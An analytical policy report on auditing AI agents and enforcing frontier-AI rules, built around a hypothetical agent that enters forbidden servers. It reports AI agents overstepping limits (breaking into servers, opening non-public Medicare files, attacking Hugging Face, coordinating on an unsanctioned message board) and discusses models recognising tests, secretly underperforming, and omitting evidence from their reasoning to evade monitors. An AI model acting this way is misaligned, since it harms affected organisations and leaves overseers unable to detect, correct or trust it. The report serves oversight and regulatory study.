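OpenAI looked separately at the tasks in which neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags, so stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain its better result. This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor on such work. It is weaker evidence of how Astra behaves with customers, whose tasks differ from those of OpenAI's engineers, and Astra may have recognised the simulation without saying so.

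Li and colleagues found that how test-like a replayed real conversation appears depends partly on which model family produced it. The difference remained even after they had another model rewrite the last several messages. An auditor using replays could therefore underestimate or overestimate a model's awareness of being tested because of where the sample conversations came from.

Tests are hardest to make realistic in high-stakes situations, where realism matters most. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models. A model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test, however convincing the details are. Larkmoor can therefore learn a lot from realistic tests about how its agent treats forbidden servers, but much less about whether the agent would resist a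 shutdown in a crisis.

### Looking inside the model

If a model may be behaving differently because it is being tested, auditors can examine its internal activity. Researchers train a simple program called a probe to detect whether the network represents its situation as a test. They can also suppress or strengthen that representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The second method is more useful to an auditor because it can suggest how the model would behave if it represented the situation as real.

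thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look somewhat safer than it is. But Anthropic also suggested that the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, which it would do in real use too. If so, suppressing the representation would weaken a safeguard and make the model look less safe than it is.

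It is also much easier to find a signal of test awareness in a model than to control it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that probes found a strong signal separating tests from real use in open models. But when the researchers injected that signal at a single layer, the behaviour of three models barely changed. They concluded that only a stronger intervention across several layers would have an effect. If Larkmoor suppressed the signal at one layer and saw no new break-ins, it could not rule out that awareness had played a part.

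### Reading the model's reasoning

Reasoning monitoring, in which a second model reads the agent's chain of thought and flags signs of deception or rule-breaking, takes fewer resources and can continue after release. When it works, it can explain a single break-in far better than a failure rate can, because it may show whether the agent misunderstood its permissions or knowingly ignored them. In May 2026, Anthropic said the stated reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 was a good reflection of what the model went on to do.

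Monitoring a model's chain of thought has become less reliable for at least one leading model. In September OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought reveals substantially less about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models did. This was mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter, and sometimes nearly empty. Astra can also complete more tasks without writing any reasoning, so a monitor may have nothing to read.

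Astra also has far more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out, than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI measured how often each model followed instructions about the form or content of that reasoning. For reasoning of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens, the word fragments that models process), Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. A model with this ability could leave evidence of misbehaviour out of its written reasoning. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra secretly underperformed in a test, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

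OpenAI obtained most of these results by telling Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. In OpenAI's tests, Astra almost never got away with sabotage when a sensitive monitor could read its actions as well as its reasoning. When an agent breaks into servers, its actions are usually visible in the logs. Monitoring works much less well against a model that deliberately does poor work, because poor work looks like an honest mistake.

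Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts were alarmed by Astra's use of "looped Transformers", a design that passes information repeatedly through the same layers, because it might encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause the change it measured. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged the company to lead an industry-wide standard on keeping reasoning readable. OpenAI concluded in its *Safety overview* (2026) that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

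METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, since a company that notices such faults would probably notice worse ones. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR believes a traditional pre-release test cannot distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its faults, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

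### Safety cases

Since each kind of evidence has gaps, developers can combine several kinds in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them for decisions about development as well as release.

A safety case for Larkmoor's agent might include four claims: the agent rarely enters forbidden servers, it doesn't behave better just because it recognises tests, a monitor would catch most break-ins, and the remaining ones would do little damage. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a reader can see which parts rest on 200 runs and which on an assumption. This makes the safety case more informative than a single pass rate. Li and colleagues argue that any safety case built on an easily recognised test must account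 for the possibility that the model recognised the test and behaved differently as a result.

A safety case is no stronger than its evidence, though, and different safeguards may miss the same problems. Suppose the tests miss a dangerous tendency one time in ten, and so does the monitor. If the misses were independent, both would miss it only one time in a hundred. But a model that recognises tests and controls what it writes in its reasoning could defeat both, so the true figure might be close to one in ten. The developer also writes the safety case, and a company with a launch date has little reason to look for failures that its safeguards share.

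An independent reviewer should therefore examine how the claims depend on each other as well as whether each is true. The case should also name the model version, the tools, the length of task and the number of agents it covers, and the discoveries that would overturn it. In 2026, for example, after incidents in its cyber evaluations came to light, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty. Larkmoor would likewise have to revise its judgement if a customer's logs showed a break-in, despite its 200 clean runs.

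## Enforcing rules on models that change or act unexpectedly

Suppose Larkmoor's agent has been on sale for three months when a customer finds in its logs that the agent entered a forbidden server. Larkmoor has retrained the model and given it a password manager since the release, so the customer's version differs somewhat from the one testers examined. To act, a regulator must learn of the break-in, decide whether a duty covers it, prove that Larkmoor broke that duty, and get the agent corrected. A country can have detailed rules for some of these steps and none for others.

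### How a regulator finds out

Regulators depend heavily on developers to report incidents, because only the developer of a closed model can see what it does for all its customers. Few countries set a deadline for these reports.

| Regime | Incidents covered | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, code of practice | Serious incidents to which the model led, directly or indirectly | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights |
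| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| US federal government | No binding rule; the FRONTIER Act bill covers loss of control and some deception | 72 hours in the bill |
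| Australia | None yet; proposed for frontier companies | "Rapidly" in the proposal |
| South Korea | Reports on risk management | None specific to incidents |
| China | None specific to loss of control | None |
| United Kingdom and Japan | None specific to frontier models | None |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer that hasn't signed the European Code must still report serious incidents "without undue delay". Signatories must follow up at least every four weeks and send a final report, including an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. Samwald and colleagues also wrote into the Code that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one. Makers of high-risk AI systems, such as some hospital software, will have separate deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days, according to Latham & Watkins'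 *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. A single break-in could therefore lead two companies to file separate reports.

The two deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) starts its 15 days when the developer discovers the incident. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) can start its 72 hours earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company in New York therefore can't gain time by keeping its internal investigation open. But both deadlines depend on what the company knows, so a developer that rarely reads its logs has longer to report than one that checks them carefully.

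Even a short reporting deadline doesn't help if the law doesn't require the incident to be reported. Larkmoor would not have to report the incident involving the customer's server to California or New York unless somebody was hurt, the damage was catastrophic, or the agent had deceived Larkmoor in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. In Europe the five-day deadline applies if the breach is "serious", but Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. Larkmoor's lawyers could therefore decide in good faith that a breach involving one server is not serious.

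The customer may be a better source of information than Larkmoor. California and New York let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and signatories of the European code must tell users about any direct channels for reporting to the company or the authorities. In Washington, the Super Intelligence Force is still building its reporting system. According to Stan, its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, a kind of incident that no federal law requires anyone to report.

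### When a changed model needs a new evaluation

Larkmoor tested the version it released in March, but the customer was using a later one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Larkmoor therefore has to keep assessing and reducing the systemic risk for as long as the model exists, though it doesn't have to notify the Commission again each time it retrains the agent.

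The code of practice is more specific and requires a signatory to repeat its full risk assessment and update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. Such grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or tools, a new way of using it, and a serious incident or near miss involving it or a similar model. If Larkmoor makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. Like the retraining, the password manager could count as such a change, since it makes it much easier for the agent to enter servers. Unless an exception applied, Larkmoor would also have to update the report on its most capable model every six months, with an update due by 1 September 2027.

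This is the best rule on updates among the regimes compared, because it lists a change in a model's tendencies as a reason to reassess the model. But Larkmoor may not know the tendencies have changed until it has tested for them, so the Code also requires lighter evaluations at trigger points, which the company chooses and justifies in its framework. For instance, Larkmoor could automatically run the repair job a few hundred times after every update and do a full assessment if the agent broke in more often than before.

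California and New York require a new transparency report by the time a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Neither law defines "substantially", but the developer must explain in its framework how it decides. Larkmoor could define a substantial modification as a ten-point gain on a programming test. An update that doubled the number of break-ins without improving the agent's programming would then need no report. Larkmoor could also argue that a password manager doesn't modify the model, because the weights stay the same. Even when a new report is required, it need only summarise the assessments that Larkmoor's framework requires, so it might contain no new test of the agent's behaviour. China also lets providers decide which updates need a new assessment.

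### When another company changes the model

Suppose a software company fine-tunes Larkmoor's agent for hospitals by training the finished model a little further on hospital data. The Commission considers the company the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the company used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Larkmoor used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 10^26. If the software company used 10^24, a hundredth of the threshold, it would take on none of the duties of a model provider.

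If the software company doesn't know Larkmoor's total and can't estimate it, the threshold drops to a third of the Act's own threshold for systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore become a provider if Larkmoor had kept its total secret, but not if Larkmoor had published it. A company above the applicable threshold must notify the Commission and meet the duties for systemic risk, but it only has to document the modification.

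The Commission set a high compute threshold so that most companies could build on existing models without taking on a frontier developer's duties, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently meet it. That is fair to small companies, but compute is a poor measure of how much a model's tendencies have changed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, training on a single correct demonstration was enough to stop a model from habitually underperforming. A hospital company could change Larkmoor's agent with as little training, for better or worse. It would be reasonable to keep the compute test for the full set of duties but require anyone who sells a fine-tuned frontier agent to rerun the original developer's alignment tests on it.

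Larkmoor may remain responsible for the hospital version in any case. The European Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's interface. Larkmoor's weights never leave its servers, so the AI Office could treat the hospital version as a further stage of Larkmoor's own model.

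The American states have no separate rule for those who modify existing models. To count as a "frontier developer", a developer must have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The software company probably has not done so, since it bought access to a finished model. The wording leaves some doubt, because the total includes the original training run as well as later fine-tuning.

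### Use inside the company before release

Larkmoor's engineers used the agent all winter before anyone could buy it. European law reaches furthest in cases like this. The Commission expects developers to estimate their computing needs before the main training run begins and to notify it then if they will cross the threshold. It also treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. If Larkmoor's agent maintained software behind a service sold in Europe, it would probably count as placed on the market. An agent that only helped researchers plan experiments might not. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies before release, as the dispute over testing showed.

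California and New York also cover training and internal use, but mainly by requiring documents. Large developers must send these states a summary of internal-use risk every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, while New York must agree to any new schedule. Neither state requires Larkmoor to test for anything in particular before its engineers start using the agent.

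South Korea's risk management duty covers a model's whole life cycle, but it is unclear how much it requires of a foreign company that has not yet launched there. China's filing rules start when a service opens to the public. The American AI Security Act would have developers submit models before release, but they could use them internally first. Australia's proposal mentions security controls during development, so its bill could cover internal use if the drafters follow the announcement closely.

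This difference in starting points matters a great deal for alignment because an agent inside its developer's network may have access to source code, training systems and the weights of other models. Few customers would give it that access.

### The files on the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until September. Albanese later said the direct implications had been minor, but that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious.

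Australia had no frontier AI law requiring OpenAI to report the incident. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution, but in November, Information Age reported that the Australian Federal Police had received no formal report of a crime, had not begun an investigation, and saw no need for further action at that stage.

The European rules would have come closest to requiring a quick report. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, whose five-day reporting deadline covers cyberattacks. If OpenAI had known of its agent's involvement by 30 June, its first report would have been due by 5 July. But a breach with minor effects may not count as "serious". The Code's category for fundamental rights concerns obligations under EU law, which would rarely apply to files in Australia. The incident could still have counted as a near miss, in which case OpenAI would have had to consider whether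 it undermined the risk assessment for the same model in Europe.

California's law was in force, but on the public facts it would not have required a report, because nobody suffered bodily injury and nothing suggests a catastrophic risk. New York's law did not yet apply in June, but it would have given the same result. The FRONTIER Act did not exist yet, but under its terms OpenAI might have had 72 hours to report a loss of control. It is debatable whether an agent that opens files on one website is out of its developer's control.

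None of these rules would have guaranteed that Australia heard about the incident. A European report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities in the EU. California may pass reports to its legislature, governor and agencies, and to the federal government. New York may share them with "other governmental entities", which could arguably include a foreign one, but it doesn't have to. In a Carnegie study, Ziosi and others expect many governments to want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. Australia should ask for reports of less serious incidents too, since the harm in this case was small and the government still had good reason to want to know. The simplest rule would require the developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered, and that organisation's government, wherever they are.

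### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a harder test of the rules, because the agents were still in an evaluation and no customer was involved. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

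Counting from 20 July, the deadlines would have fallen as follows:

- New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July, if the law had been in force.
- The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would have ended on the same day, which happens to be the day its sponsors introduced the bill.
- The European code's five days ended on 25 July.
- California's 15 days ended on 4 August.

Europe had the strongest claim to a report. The Code lists cyberattacks by name, and its reporting deadline applies even if the company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved. OpenAI could have argued that the Act doesn't cover testing before release, which is disputed. Whether the agents ran on a model that was already on sale would also have mattered.

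The Commission might not have punished even a clear breach. It could not fine model developers until 2 August, eight days after the deadline. It had also promised that in the first year the AI Office would treat signatories who had not fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. The courts would have to decide whether the Commission could later penalise a company for missing a deadline in July.

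California could have demanded a report only for deception. The law exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but this one tested hacking, so the exemption would not clearly have applied. The state would still have had to prove the deception, and the agents' unsanctioned message board might have been evidence of it.

The other regimes would have required little or nothing. China's rules on generative AI exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public. Britain and Japan had no reporting duty for frontier developers. South Korea would have required the developer to manage the risk, but not to report the attack by a fixed date.

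To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have needed a better-sealed test environment and someone watching the agents in real time. Faster reporting would not have stopped it, and none of the incident rules sets a standard for containment or monitoring. A law that makes developers run more alignment tests should include such standards, because these tests deliberately give agents the chance to misbehave.

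### Proving a breach

After Larkmoor's agent entered the customer's server, the regulator might obtain the logs and find 12 break-ins in 4,000 jobs, or 0.3 per cent. No law in the comparison defines how many would be too many. China's numerical limits apply only to the content of answers, and in Europe and the American states Larkmoor sets its own limits. There is no agreed standard of alignment for the regulator to apply.

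The regulator may also fail to reproduce the behaviour. If the true rate is 0.3 per cent and the regulator runs the same job 200 times, there is about a 55 per cent chance that it will see no break-in. By then Larkmoor may have replaced the model, and its lawyers can say that the customer's network was unusual. Samwald and colleagues require evaluations to be reproducible and to predict behaviour outside the test, but a break-in at a customer's site isn't an evaluation, and nobody set up the conditions to be repeatable.

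The original logs are therefore better evidence than a rerun. Signatories of the Code must keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, but a regulator who wants to know why the agent acted as it did will also need the model itself. Developers should have to keep a frozen copy of every version they sell, with its tools and instructions, for as long as someone could bring a case over it, since storage costs little compared with training.

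In California, the case would depend on Larkmoor's own framework. If the company promised in that framework to test every update for break-ins and skipped the test in May, the attorney general has a simple case.

If the framework contains no such promise, the state could still accuse Larkmoor of making a misleading statement, for instance if the company had publicly claimed that its agent stays out of forbidden servers. But the law covers only statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and whether it follows its framework. It also excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company with 200 clean test runs would have a decent defence.

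If Larkmoor is based abroad, the regulator has to get all this evidence from another country. The European Union requires foreign developers to appoint an authorised representative before they place a model on the market, and South Korea requires the same of large foreign companies. Without such a representative, an Australian official has to rely on Larkmoor's cooperation or on help from American authorities.

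Regulators would do better to prove process failures than to argue about rates. They can establish from documents whether Larkmoor tested the May update, whether anyone read the logs, and what the company did when it first saw a break-in. They don't need an agreed number or a rerun for any of this. But a company can follow every step of a good process and still sell an agent that breaks into servers, so regulators also need some way to act when nobody has broken a rule.

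### Getting the model corrected

Because Larkmoor's weights are closed, the company can change the agent for every customer at once. It could restore the March version within hours, remove the agent's access to the password manager, or add a monitor that stops the agent when it tries to connect to a new server. These are quick fixes, and restoring the March version works only if that version behaved better. Retraining might remove the tendency itself, but it takes longer and can introduce new faults.

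The regulator then has to decide when the repair is good enough. If the old rate was 0.3 per cent, it would take about 1,000 runs without a recurrence to show with 95 per cent confidence that the new rate is lower. Those runs should include networks like the customer's. If the regulator simply takes Larkmoor's word for the repair, the agent may be back in the server a month later.

Rules are much harder to enforce when a model's weights are open. Suppose Larkmoor had published the model for anyone to download. In Europe the company's duties would be largely the same, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk. The Commission could order a recall, and Larkmoor could take down the files and publish a corrected version. But it could not change the copies people had already downloaded, and some users would prefer to keep the old version.

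The compute test for modifiers leaves another gap. Someone could download the weights, use 10^22 FLOP to train the agent to be bolder, and pass it on. They would not be a provider under the Commission's test, and Larkmoor would have no control over the new version. A developer can also state clearly that its model is not for use in the Union. A company that then builds the model into a product for Europeans becomes the model's provider, and must by law assess a model it did not train and whose training records it may never see.

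Almost all the useful safety work on open-weight models therefore has to happen before release. If a developer might want to correct something later, that is a reason to test longer first, including on copies that testers have deliberately fine-tuned to behave badly.

### Monitoring, orders, a new offence and liability

Continuous monitoring is the most direct remedy when a regulator can't reproduce a result. Larkmoor could record how often its agent tries to enter a server without permission, across millions of real jobs, and report the figure to a regulator every month. A rise after an update would show up within days, in a sample far larger than any test's. Customers may object to the developer reading their logs, but a monitor can count attempts without copying the files involved. It would miss any attempts it failed to recognise, and it doesn't work on open-weight models that run on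 other people's machines.

Corrective orders would deal with the lack of a numerical standard. A regulator must prove that Larkmoor broke a duty in order to fine it, but should be able to order a repair by showing only that the agent keeps entering forbidden servers and that a reasonable change would reduce this. The European Union has this kind of power for systemic risks, and Trahan's revisions to the FRONTIER Act would create one in the United States. The lower burden of proof is justified if courts can review such orders quickly, because an order to fix a product costs a company much less than a penalty or a ban.

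The "failure to prevent" offence suggested to the Australian government would address a different obstacle, that no human intended the break-in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Prosecutors would have to show that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. They would not have to show what the agent or its developers intended, or that the company had broken a promise in its own framework.

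Much would depend on what counts as reasonable steps. Courts would probably look at what other developers do, so if nobody audits for unprompted break-ins, a company that skips those audits may seem reasonable. The offence would therefore work better alongside a duty to test than in place of one. The offence also requires harm, so it might not cover an incident like the one at Medicare. The same review suggested criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", which could apply without harm, but only where a regulation had been broken.

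Liability would let the people affected bring the case themselves. The state frontier laws offer them little help, since New York's gives private individuals no right to sue under it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Larkmoor's customer could still sue under its contract or the general law of negligence, but it would have to prove the loss caused by the break-in, and a single unauthorised entry may cause almost none. Liability is therefore weak against small, frequent misbehaviour, which also gives the earliest warning of something worse.

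Liability could do more for open weights, where an order to withdraw the model comes too late. A developer that had to pay for foreseeable damage done by copies of its model would have a financial reason to check for dangerous tendencies before publishing the weights. Courts would struggle to divide the blame between the developer and whoever modified or used the copy, and a small laboratory might be unable to pay. Requiring developers to carry insurance would help when they can't pay, though insurers would need audit results to set a price.
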